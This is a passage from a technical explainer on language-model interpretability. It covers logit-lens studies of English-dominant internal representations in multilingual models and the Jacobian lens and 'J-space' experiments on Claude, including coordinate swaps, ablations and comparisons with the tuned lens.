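| Swallow | Llama-2 with further training, 90% of it Japanese | A mixture of English and Japanese, for Japanese answers |
| LLM-jp | Half English, half Japanese | Japanese, for Japanese repetition and cloze prompts |
| Baichuan-2 | Mainly Chinese | Chinese, for English text |
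| BLOOM | A fairly balanced mixture of languages | None clearly |

The leading language can also depend on the language of the answer. In LLM-jp, Japanese words led English ones when the answer was in Chinese, but English words led when it was in French. *OpenSeal* (2026), on training a Southeast Asian language model, found that when the model was given Chinese cloze prompts, English words led at layer 24 throughout training. The lead was generally weaker in a version trained on multilingual text than in one trained only on pairs of translations.

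These results show that English has no special role in the architecture, but they do not distinguish the second explanation from the third, since the main training language is also the most frequent one. Evidence from BLOOM is more useful for this. Wu and colleagues found that its middle-layer states for an English sentence and its Chinese translation were more alike than those for unrelated sentences, although the tokens nearest to its states were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. A model can therefore have similar states for sentences with the same meaning even when no language dominates the tokens nearest to those states.

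Similarity between a model's hidden states in English and in another language is weaker evidence on its own. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that this similarity was greatest for languages with plenty of training text. English was the only reference language, so the hidden states for those other languages may resemble one another just as closely.

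In longer texts, English words appear mainly where the output has a noun or a verb. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word had appeared first. As Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared before "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but no English equivalent appeared before "du" or "le". For Mandarin, which shares no spellings with English, the share of words preceded by an English equivalent ranged from 41% in Aya-23-35B, trained on 23 languages, to 71% in Gemma-2-27B, trained mainly on English.

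Schut and colleagues conclude that models make their main word choices in a space closest to English. In Llama and Aya, though, English equivalents rarely appeared internally before determiners. This counts against the idea that the models compose the whole sentence in English, and also against a simple frequency effect. Under either explanation, we would expect "the" to appear before "le", especially under the frequency explanation, since "the" is among the most common English tokens.

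### Moving concepts between languages

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used activation patching to change concept and language separately. One prompt had Llama-2 7B translate "book" from German into Italian, and another had it translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the state at the last position of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. When they patched layer 11 or earlier, the model still gave the Chinese word for "lemon". Patching a layer from 12 to about 16 produced "limone", the Italian for "lemon", and patching later layers produced "libro", the Italian for "book". The output language was thus set at that position in earlier layers than the concept, and a patch could change the language without changing the concept.

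This pattern could also arise if a model stored a separate version of each concept for every input language, but averaging those versions should then blur them. Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for one concept over several translation prompts, none of which used English as the input or output language, and put the average in place of the French word's state in the French-to-Chinese prompt. The model gave the concept's Chinese name a higher probability than after a patch from a single prompt. Several other models, including one trained specifically to be multilingual, showed the same improvement.

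This is good evidence that the states for a concept in different languages have a large part in common, but it doesn't show that this part is language-neutral. If the model first translated every input word into English, all the states would represent the same English word, and averaging them would work just as well.

In a steering experiment, Schut and colleagues computed a direction for a topic, such as animals, from sentences in one language and added it to the model's activations while the model wrote in another. Directions from English sentences worked best, even better than those from the output language. This favours the first explanation, although a model trained mostly on English may simply yield cleaner directions from English sentences.

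Wu and colleagues found less of an advantage for English. They added the difference between Llama-3's states for "Good" and "Bad" while it continued Spanish and Chinese texts. This changed the sentiment about as well as using the equivalent Spanish or Chinese words. Likewise, *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) reports that Spanish, German and French gave results comparable to English on school mathematics problems.

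Those directions came from hidden states, which contain much that the logit lens does not show. Wu and colleagues also tested the readout's own directions on Python code, where "range" can take an end value alone or a start and an end. They subtracted the unembedding row for "end" from the row for "start" and added the result to Llama-2's state at layer 17, just after the opening bracket. The model then added a start value in up to 67% of 159 calls that had only an end value. Similarly, researchers changed an answer Claude gave in Chinese by swapping English antonyms inside the model.

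Changing the directions that produce the English words can change the output, so the words are more than a by-product of the lens, at least in these cases. But the output would change whether the model worked in English or used neutral concepts that lie close to English words, because moving a state along an English direction also changes the concept.

### A preference for English before the content

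Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, separated the preference for English from the concept being translated. They chose sentences that Google's 34-layer Gemma-3-4B translated well in one language pair (e.g. Hindi to English) but badly in another (e.g. Kashmiri to Chinese). They then copied the state at the last position of the successful prompt into the failing one. As controls, they copied in a state from a different sentence and an average over all sentences.

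When the successful prompt asked for English, patches at layers 15 and 16 switched most outputs to English. Control patches worked just as well, so the switch did not depend on the sentence's content. From layer 17, patches from the matching sentence gave better translations than patches from a different one. Accuracy on reading-comprehension questions similarly rose from 22% to 71% between layers 16 and 17 after a matching patch, while patches from another question left it near chance. Patches from prompts that asked for Swedish instead of Norwegian rarely worked, and only around layer 24. The stages came in the same order in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, though they were less distinct in Llama.

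A general preference for English that arises before the content would put "flower" ahead of 花 as soon as the concept became available. This supports the third explanation. But the patched states came from prompts for English output, so they show when a request for English takes effect, and a prompt for Chinese output may not contain the same signal. The order in which language and concept appear is also unsettled for other languages, because Italian was in place before the concept in the experiment by Dumas and colleagues.

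Zhong and colleagues also found that they could change the language of a readout without changing its meaning. For 30 English–Japanese word pairs, they averaged the difference between Swallow's states at layers 26 and 40. Adding this average to the layer-26 states changed the top-ranked words from English to Japanese.

The size of English's lead also depends on the method used to measure it. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared the logit lens and the tuned lens with a method that does not use the vocabulary. This third method models each language's hidden states as a cluster and estimates which cluster a new state belongs to. On exam questions in languages other than English, the logit lens gave English far more weight than the cluster method did, most clearly in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1. The tuned lens also favoured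 the language of the question.

These results are compatible, since a state can resemble other Turkish states while the nearest rows of the unembedding matrix belong to English words. But they mean that the logit lens cannot measure how much of a model's processing is in English. The evidence best fits a mixture of the second and third explanations, in which languages share much of a concept's representation and a partly separate component makes English words rank first. Literal translation through English fits less well, because BLOOM has no leading language and the function words are missing.

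### Romanised words in the last layers

Some readouts contain the right word in the target language but in the wrong script. Saji, Husain and colleagues had Llama-2 7B translate the French "porte" ("door") into Hindi in *RomanLens* (2025). Between layers 20 and 29, the logit lens showed pieces of "darwaza", the Hindi word in Latin letters, before the word appeared in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi.

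In the last ten layers of Gemma-2 9B, a romanised piece sometimes had a probability above 0.1 in six of the seven languages tested, all except Chinese. The rate at a given layer was at most about 1% for the first token of a word, but reached about 20% for the last token.

*The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) extended this to transliteration, where the model only has to rewrite a word in another script. When Llama-2-13B rewrote "kaduva", the Malayalam word for "tiger", in Devanagari, the readouts again showed Latin letters before Devanagari ones. Across five models, romanised pieces appeared in the last ten layers more often than Saji and colleagues had found in translation, repetition and cloze tasks. Gurgurov and colleagues treat this as evidence of what the lens can decode, not of what causes the output.

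Their causal tests concern the choice of script. In Llama-3.1-8B, they took the activations of five late attention heads from a run on a Hindi prompt in Devanagari and inserted them into a run on the romanised version. Doing this at every generated token switched the output to Devanagari for all 70 test prompts, while using five random heads never did. On Devanagari prompts, disabling the ten most influential heads switched 20% of the answers to Latin script. This suggests that Latin script is a fallback, though other parts of the model kept most answers in Devanagari. Testing the romanised readout itself would require removing "darwaza" from the late-layer states and checking whether the model still produced the Hindi word.

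The vocabulary may explain part of both effects. Wendler and colleagues observed that the English lead was weaker where the target language had its own single-token words. All of their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with only 13% of their Russian words. The lens cannot rank a word of several tokens as a whole, so an English or romanised token may be the closest match available.

### When the English answer is a different answer

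Occasionally, the middle layers differ from the output in the answer as well as the language. Zhong and colleagues asked models in Japanese which month the school year starts in Japan. Llama-2's later layers gave the correct answer, April, but its middle layers ranked "nine" or "September", when American schools start, higher. In Swallow, "nine" ranked first at only one layer, and LLM-jp did not show the error.

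Grouping translations would not remove this disagreement, because April and September are different concepts. A model working in English would make this kind of error, but so would a model using a concept of the school year shared across languages, if it had learned that concept mostly from American text. The example is a single prompt without an intervention, so it does not show whether the later layers corrected the September answer or reached April independently.

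## Unspoken intermediate steps in Claude

When Claude, Anthropic's language model, completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it outputs "8". Partway through the layers, the readout contains "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Unlike "flower" and 花 in the Llama-2 experiments, which were two words for one concept, "spider" and "8" are different concepts, and the model needs the first to find the second. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens to find such words, then changed them inside the model to see whether the answer changed too. Most of the results concern Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study numbers layers by percentage of depth, so layer 71 is 71% of the way through the model.

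### Deriving the Jacobian lens

The logit lens decodes a middle state as though the remaining layers added nothing. The Jacobian lens replaces that assumption with an estimate of what those layers do on average. Suppose an experimenter adds a tiny vector δ to the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t. The later layers transform the change and attention carries it forward, so the final state shifts at position t and at later positions. If δ is small enough, the shift at any such position t′ is proportional to it:

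shift in h(L, t′) ≈ [ ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) ] · δ

The expression in square brackets is a Jacobian, a matrix of partial derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number of the final state changes with the j-th number of the middle state.

A Jacobian depends on the text and on the two positions. Gurnee and colleagues computed Jacobians on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to a model's training data, and averaged them:

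J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) over texts, t and t′ ≥ t

This leaves one square matrix per layer. Multiplying a hidden state by the matrix estimates the state's average effect on final states, and the model's own output formula turns the result into a ranking of tokens:

p(ℓ) = softmax( W · norm( J(ℓ) · h(ℓ) ) )

If J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this formula is the same as the logit lens. The later layers would produce the identity, up to a constant factor, if their additions did not depend on the middle state, because a change to that state would then reach the end unaltered. The constant factor arises because the average includes later positions, which the change would not reach, and the normalisation cancels it.

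The toy model shows why the averaging matters. Its middle state is (1, 2), and the logit lens ranks France first. Suppose that on prompts asking for a capital, the later layer adds 1.5 times the second coordinate to the first and −0.5 times the second coordinate to itself, and that on all other prompts it adds nothing. On a capital prompt, the Jacobian has the rows (1, 1.5) and (0, 0.5). Multiplying it by (1, 2) gives (4, 1), so a lens built from this prompt alone would rank Paris first instead of France. If one prompt in ten asks for a capital, the averaged matrix has the rows (1, 0.15) and (0, 0.95). Multiplying it by (1, 2) gives (1.3, 1.9), which ranks France first again. The average mostly reflects what a state makes the model likely to output in general, and gives little weight to how the model uses that state on one kind of prompt.

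*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of invited responses, includes one by Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He explains why the average should include later positions. When a model processes the name in "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it already retrieves much of what it knows about Jordan, including basketball. "Basketball" is unlikely to come right after "Jordan" but likely to come a few words later. Nanda also points out that a tiny change doesn't set off further reasoning in the later layers, so the Jacobian mostly reflects what the state already contains, without the associations that later layers would add.

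### Swapping one concept for another

Each row of W · J(ℓ) is a direction that belongs to one vocabulary token. The further a hidden state extends along that direction, the higher the token scores. Gurnee and colleagues used these directions for a causal intervention, the coordinate swap. To replace "spider" with "ant", they measured how much of each direction the state contained, exchanged the two amounts and left the rest of the state alone. If V is the matrix with the two directions as its columns, and V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which finds the best-fitting amounts even when the directions overlap, then

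c = V⁺ · h

h′ = h + V · ( c with its two entries exchanged − c )

The swap turns a state with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" into one with 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". Applying it at every position of the prompt changed Claude's top answer from 8 to 6.

A similar swap changed a rhyme that Claude had planned. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The readout already contained "fight" at the start of the second line. Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", so the planned rhyme had influenced the word that preceded it.

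In another prompt, Claude saw a series of past choices between A and B, ending in A, and was told that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad. It then had to answer with a single letter, either repeating the last choice or switching. The prompt named both strategies, but only the one that suited the outcome ranked high in the middle layers at the end of the prompt. Swapping the two strategies reversed Claude's choice in both cases.

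Intermediate steps appeared in order when Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 with 49. At the last position, 21 reached the top rank around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Both 21 and 42 would count as misses under top-1 agreement, although each is a correct result needed for the next operation.

The same order appeared in a test that did not use the lens. Gurnee and colleagues averaged Opus's hidden states over many prompts in which the first sum was 21, did the same for prompts with a different sum, and added the difference between the averages to the state at a single layer. Adding it around layer 71 changed the answer, but adding it at earlier or later layers had no effect. Replacing 42 worked around layer 79, and replacing 49 worked only in the last few layers.

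In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 21 with 63 made 133 the top answer, while replacing 42 with 63 made it 70. The later layers must have performed different operations on 63 in the two cases, since 63 × 2 + 7 is 133 and 63 + 7 is 70. The readout also contained "doubled", and replacing it with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. Replacing the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the model apparently performed the first addition using information that these token directions do not capture.

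The English antonyms that accompany a Chinese answer are harder to interpret. When the prompt asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), Claude answered 大 ("big"). The middle layers contained the Chinese answer, the English words "big" and "bigger", and the word "Chinese". Swapping "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed the output to 长 ("long"). However, Nanda expects English and Chinese words for the same concept to have similar directions. If so, the swap may have changed the Chinese candidates directly.

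### How often the swap works

Gurnee and colleagues tested the swap on 50 two-hop prompts, which require one unspoken fact to find another. They chose each replacement concept at random from the same category as the original and counted the swap as successful if the answer implied by the replacement became the top-ranked output. The swap succeeded in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and in 70% with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

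The swap could also work without an intermediate step. If the direction for "spider" contained some of the direction for "8", replacing it with the direction for "ant" would also bring in some of the direction for "6". Nanda describes a related possibility for a prompt about the capital of the country that makes champagne. The model might combine a general notion of Frenchness with the notion of a capital city and reach Paris without first identifying France. In either case, swapping the intermediate concept and swapping the answer should start to work at about the same depth. But Gurnee and colleagues found that the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This is good evidence for a separate step in Claude, although in Nanda's replication on an open Qwen model, swapping the answer was always more effective.

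Swaps were less reliable in a test of whether Claude can use the same concept to answer different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, language and continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. The full test used four questions each about countries, months, animals and number words. Only 76 of the 192 swaps made the implied answer Claude's top answer, and 101 did when the experimenters doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps succeeded, but none of the 48 number swaps did. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, calls this meaningful evidence that different operations reuse a concept, but not that the concept fully controls the answer.

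Most failures occurred when the original concept's direction was weak in the hidden state before the swap. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that Claude may handle small numbers outside the part of the state that the lens can decode, or may represent them in directions that don't match the number tokens. The second explanation cannot hold for every number, because swapping 21 for 63 did change the arithmetic answer.

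### The J-space

A vocabulary has more tokens than a hidden state has numbers, so a combination of enough token directions can reproduce any state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of vectors made by adding a few token directions, usually no more than 25, with nonnegative weights. The J-space component of a hidden state is the nearest such vector, and the remainder is the rest of the state. For example, if the nearest vector is 3 units of the "spider" direction plus 1 unit of the "legs" direction, that sum is the J-space component, however large the remainder is.

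*J-Space* estimates how many directions are active at once by adding directions until the next one improves the match less than a random direction would. The median in the middle layers was about 25. These directions never explained more than 10% of the variance in hidden states beyond what random directions could explain. The paper warns against reading this as 10% of the model's dimensions and notes that variance does not translate directly into an amount of information.

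Having 25 active tokens also does not mean having 25 separate ideas. As Claude read a list of 80 unrelated words, only about six of the words it had already read appeared in the readouts at any one comma, even when the count included every middle layer. When all the words came from one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few items, including words Claude had not yet reached. When the category changed, the old words disappeared within a few items. In these cases, the readout reflects the current topic more than it records the prompt.

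The J-space component of a concept's vector has most of the effect on unspoken steps, although it accounts for little of the vector's variance. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each intermediate concept without using the lens. For "China", they averaged the hidden states over prompts that implied China in different ways, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. The J-space component typically explained 10 to 15% of a vector's variance. They then swapped the J-space component and the rest of the vector separately on 90 two-hop prompts.

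| What the experimenters swapped | Answers that followed the swap |
|---|---|
| The J-lens token directions themselves | 60% |
| The J-space component of the averaged vector | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% |

The result in the last row explains most of the remainder's effect. Later layers could use the remainder to reconstruct the concept and add it back to the J-space. Holding the J-space coordinates at their original values prevented this, and few answers then followed the swap.

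The results were similar when Claude reported a choice. Asked to think of a sport and then name it, Claude answered "Soccer", and swapping "Soccer" for "Rugby" changed the answer to "Rugby". Across 14 categories, swapping the J-space components of the averaged vectors put the new item among the top five outputs on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainders were swapped. This result is less surprising than the one for unspoken steps, because the lens selects directions that make the model more likely to say a word. Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace" of a theory about conscious access in the human brain. But Anthropic's summary of the study, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), leaves open whether Claude feels anything.

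### Holding a concept while copying a sentence

The readout can also contain concepts unrelated to the text Claude is writing. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook", in the middle of "crookedly", "orange" ranked first in a range of layers, and "lemon", "fruit", "thoughts" and "imagery" also appeared. The next token, "edly", took over only in the last layers. When they told Claude to work out 3² − 2 instead, the readout changed from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then to "seven". The readout and the output differ here because the prompt asked Claude to think about one thing while writing another.

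The concept almost never appeared in the readout when the prompt didn't mention it. But naming it somewhere in the prompt had nearly as strong an effect as telling Claude to focus on it, so priming may explain much of the result. Telling Claude not to think about the concept left it at about the same level as only naming it. Telling Claude that the concept was irrelevant reduced it well below that level. This reduction is better evidence that instructions can control the readout, since that prompt also named the concept.

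Claude held two unrelated concepts at the same token about as often as chance would predict, but a concept and the answer to a calculation almost never appeared at the same token. When Claude had both a concept and a calculation to work on, the answer reached the top five somewhere in the copied sentence on 72% of trials, down from 95% when the calculation was the only extra task.

In a further variation, Claude had to copy a sentence without thinking about a named person, place or thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The forbidden concept appeared in nearly every trial. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the base model, before Anthropic trained it to act as an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret these words as a sign that the model monitors its own failure, but the instruction may have produced them.

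A word can appear in the readout without describing how the model has encoded the text. When the experimenters told Claude to imagine that a piece of JavaScript code was Python, "python" rose sharply in the readout, but Claude's representation of the code itself apparently changed little. They measured this with a probe for real Python code, from which they had removed the J-space component. The instruction left the probe's score near its baseline, while real examples of the imagined property raised it by three to six standard deviations across the four kinds of text they tested.

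### A readout that drives only some tasks

The Spanish-to-French test distinguishes between a word appearing in the readout and Claude using it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a Spanish passage that did not name its language, did the same with seven other passages, and set four kinds of task. They then replaced "Spanish" with "French" at the question's tokens.

| Task | Original answer | After the swap |
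|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

The language's name appeared in the readout at similar rates in all four tasks. Across the eight passages, the model's answers followed the swap almost every time when it had to name the language or answer a question that depended on it, while the other two tasks were largely unaffected. Other answers changed in the same way, from "Hola" to "Bonjour" and from the peseta to the franc.

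The result shows that the same word, at the same tokens, can determine the answer to one question and have no effect on another task. Continuing a passage may still sometimes depend on "Spanish" in the J-space, because the swap covered only the question and Claude could use the Spanish passage itself to continue the text.

Claude can also use information that does not appear in the readout. To continue text with a fixed line width, a model has to keep track of how many characters each line contains. Claude broke the lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When asked how long a line was, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the readout at 20 positions in the prompt. The experimenters then swapped the numbers in the forties for the corresponding ones in the sixties, which changed the answer to 65 but did not move the line breaks.

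For a third question, Claude had to give only the first letter of the line's length. It answered F, for forty-six, and the swap changed the answer to S. Numbers appeared at even more positions than when Claude had to state the length, although it never output a number. The results were similar across 11 passages.

A word can also rank highly inside the model because the task requires the model to avoid saying it. In a test with 63 prompts, Claude read a sentence that implied a country, such as one about croissants and the Louvre for France, and had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the direction for "France" from layers 38 to 54 hardly affected how well Claude could name France when asked to. But when the task was to name another country, the same change made Claude about five times as likely to answer "France" by mistake. Removing the direction from layers 75 to 92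 made "France" less likely in both tasks. The direction therefore helped Claude avoid the word in the earlier layers and produce it in the later ones.

### Removing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues tested what depends on the J-space as a whole by ablating the ten most active token directions at every position across a band of layers. They did not ablate the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would not simply prevent the model from saying its answer. They ran light, medium and heavy versions, which covered different ranges of layers.

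Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on the two-hop prompts from nearly perfect to nearly zero. On ordinary text, the ablations changed far fewer predictions. When they did change a prediction, Claude still gave a plausible next word, but the word didn't reflect something Claude had worked out from the context, such as the topic of a medical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name.

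In tests on 14 tasks, even heavy ablation had little effect on answering multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, classifying sentiment or judging whether a sentence was grammatical. But the ablated Sonnet 4.5 did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 on two-hop questions, analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets, decoding a simple cipher and TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge. Ablation affected school mathematics problems much less when Claude wrote out its working than when it answered directly, presumably because the written steps replaced the unspoken ones.

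Gurnee and colleagues interpret the division as automatic versus flexible processing. The tasks do not fit this division perfectly, since many TriviaQA questions require only a remembered fact. The tasks on which performance held up mostly involve choosing between options or finding words already in the text, while most of those on which it fell require Claude to produce its own answer. *J-Space* also notes that stronger ablations, or ablations in later layers, can make the text less coherent, so the effects are not entirely selective.

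Much of the readout can change without changing the model's top next-token prediction. The experimenters disabled the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that most strongly copy J-space content between positions. In the most affected layers, only 67% of the readout's top 25 tokens remained in the top 25, compared with 86% after disabling the same number of random heads. The top next-token prediction changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

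### Layers and concepts the lens cannot decode

The Jacobian lens is most useful between about layers 38 and 92. The readout's agreement with the next token is near zero in most of the early layers, rises slowly through the middle, and jumps in the last few. In those last layers, the readout mainly predicts the next token, as when "edly" replaced "orange" in the copying task. Next-token predictions sometimes appear in the middle layers too, and Gurnee and colleagues have no formal criterion for separating an intermediate concept from an upcoming word.

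In roughly the first third of the model, most readouts are noise. The early states may contain no concepts that the model could put into words, or the averaged matrix may be a poor approximation across so many remaining layers. An experiment with artificial inputs suggests that the model's processing changes at around layer 38. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of the starting vectors of two countries. In the early layers, the hidden state reflected the proportions of the mixture. From about layer 38, it was usually close to one country or the other, even when they measured this without the lens. This does not show that the earlier layers lack content the model could verbalise.

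Like the logit lens, the Jacobian lens is limited to single tokens. When the unspoken step was "photosynthesis", the closest readout was the fragment "phot", and both readouts and swaps became much less reliable as words grew longer. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the failed swaps. The lens also does not show how the model connects the tokens it ranks, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear with no indication of how they are related. At some positions, even in the middle layers, the top-ranked tokens make no sense to human readers, and the researchers do not know whether these are noise or concepts without a one-token name.

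## How the choice of decoding method changes the result

In the toy model, the logit lens ranks France first for the middle state (1, 2), while Paris ranks first in the final distribution. A lens that swaps the two coordinates before applying W turns the state into (2, 1) and gives logits of 2 for Paris, 1.5 for "the" and 1 for France. Paris now ranks first with a probability of 0.51, and the divergence from the final distribution falls from 0.93 to 0.19 nats. Only the lens has changed, and which readout is right depends on how the later layers use each coordinate.

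The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens differ in the same way. Each computes

p(ℓ) = softmax( W · norm( M · h(ℓ) + b ) )

with its own matrix M and vector b. The logit lens uses the identity matrix and no b. The tuned lens learns both from the model's final predictions. The Jacobian lens uses the averaged Jacobian as M and has no b.

The appendices of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* apply all three decoding methods to a prompt whose answer, "red", requires first identifying the planet Mars. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onward. The Jacobian lens ranked "color" first, then "Mars", then "red" as the layers progressed. The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but before layer 58 it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". So at every layer after 38 where the Jacobian lens ranked "color" or "Mars"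 first, the tuned lens's top token matched the output while the Jacobian lens's did not, even though both lenses were decoding the same hidden state.

### Predicting the final state or nudging it

Neel Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* compares the tuned lens to a linear regression, which finds the straight line that best predicts one quantity from another. The tuned lens's estimate of the final state therefore includes whatever the later layers usually add, whereas the Jacobian mostly leaves those additions out.

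A regression and a Jacobian can rank the same tokens differently. Suppose the middle state contains an amount x of "France", which is 0 in some texts and 1 in others. The later layers pass x on unchanged and add 3 units of "Paris" whenever x is above 0.5. In a regression over many texts, each unit of "France" comes with 3 units of "Paris", so at x = 1 the regression scores Paris at 3 and France at 1. The Jacobian measures the effect of a small change in x around 0 or 1, which does not alter the amount of "Paris", so it scores France at 1 and Paris at 0.

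The two methods can also give the same result. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, the average Jacobian equals the slope of the least-squares regression. In the example, suppose x follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a steep ramp replaces the sudden jump. Many texts now fall near the ramp, where a nudge changes the amount of "Paris". Both methods give a slope of about 2.4, so both rank "Paris" first.

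Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that real hidden states are far from Gaussian, because a few activations are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. They derive a different account, in which the weight the lens gives to a direction is the product of three factors: the size of its effect on the final states, how steady that effect is over the following tokens, and how similar it is from one text to another. If a direction raises a word's logit by 2 in half of all texts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its average effect is zero, so the lens omits it even though it affects every text. In four open models, the directions that the lens favoured scored higher than random directions on all three factors.

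A regression also learns only from the ways hidden states vary between real texts, whereas the Jacobian includes the effects of changes that would push a state away from anything a real text produces. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) expected the realistic changes to account for most of the Jacobian lens's success, but found that much of it came from the unrealistic ones. The paper suggests that these still reflect the model's training. Even so, a token's rank may depend partly on how the model responds to states it never encounters.

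### Six tests with a known intermediate step

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts. Each prompt required a known concept that was neither in the text nor the predicted next token. They chose one position in each prompt and counted the concept as recovered at k if it appeared among the readout's top k tokens at any layer. They combined the results for many values of k into one score, which would be 1 for a lens that always ranked the concept first.

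On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on two-hop questions and on passages that evoke an unnamed concept, and large on multilingual prompts, order of operations in arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. The tuned lens scored below both other lenses. It recovered almost nothing from the evocative passages and the rhymes, where the next token at the chosen position was a full stop or a line break.

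An online tutorial, *The Jacobian lens*, ran the same six sets on the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, with a lens fitted on 100 prompts.

| Task | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | 0.781 | 0.432 |
| Order of operations | 0.638 | 0.242 |
| Two-hop questions | 0.530 | 0.262 |
| Multilingual prompts | 0.484 | 0.265 |
| Evocative passages | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| Rhymes | 0.039 | 0.031 |

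The last two rows are close to zero for both lenses. A model this small may not compute those concepts at all.

These tests suit a lens meant to find intermediate steps. When Gurnee and colleagues instead measured agreement with Claude's next-token distribution, the tuned lens did best at every depth. The Jacobian lens did worst, with a higher KL divergence from the output than even the logit lens through most of the network. They regard this as an advantage because they did not design the lens to anticipate the output.

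Interventions are a fairer test because they don't require assuming whether a readout should match the output. On two-hop prompts, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the output distribution about twice as much as removing the logit lens's or the tuned lens's direction. Part of that difference arises because the Jacobian lens derives its directions from effects on later states. Swaps are stronger evidence because a swap succeeds only if it produces one particular new answer. In all three sizes of Claude, swaps along the Jacobian lens's directions succeeded substantially more often than swaps along the other two lenses'.

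The comparison may also help explain why the tuned lens finds common words in the first layers of models such as Pythia. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix was effectively the identity. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the vector b, its readouts became almost the same as the logit lens's. The tuned lens's better predictions in those layers therefore came from b, which is the same for every text. If this also holds for Pythia, the tuned lens produces "the" in early layers because the word is common in general, and the hidden state contributes little.

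### How much the future tokens contribute

Gurnee and colleagues also built versions of the Jacobian lens that use a state's effects on only the current position or only later positions, and they describe the results as fairly consistent. But Nanda notes that, on the same scores, the current-only version beats the logit lens only mildly, and he concludes that future tokens explain the rest of the full Jacobian lens's advantage. The score may understate the current-only version's advantage over the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues found that its readouts were better in earlier layers, but the score gives full credit for a concept found at any layer, and most concepts are probably still present in later layers, where the logit lens works well.

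Yan and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Qwen3-8B, counting the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate concept appeared in the top ten. The average count per prompt was 18.7 with the full lens, 17.1 with the current-only version and 15.0 with the future-only version. Leaving out future tokens reduced the count by about 9% overall, but the effect varied by task. The count fell from 40.1 to 33.6 on multilingual prompts and rose from 14.4 to 16.1 on misspelled words.

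This is compatible with Nanda's reading, because the experiment did not include a logit lens. A current-only lens could keep most of the sightings and still have only a small lead over the logit lens. The experiment does show that the two kinds of effect overlap, since the future-only version still predicted the next token to some extent, even though it was fitted without effects on the current position. Keeping only the 20% of position pairs with the strongest effects gave 22.1 sightings, more than any of these versions.

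### Replications on Qwen, Gemma and GPT-2

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated several of the Claude experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and found broadly the same phenomena. They fitted the lens on only 25 prompts of 128 tokens each and skipped the first four positions, where the hidden states were unusually large.

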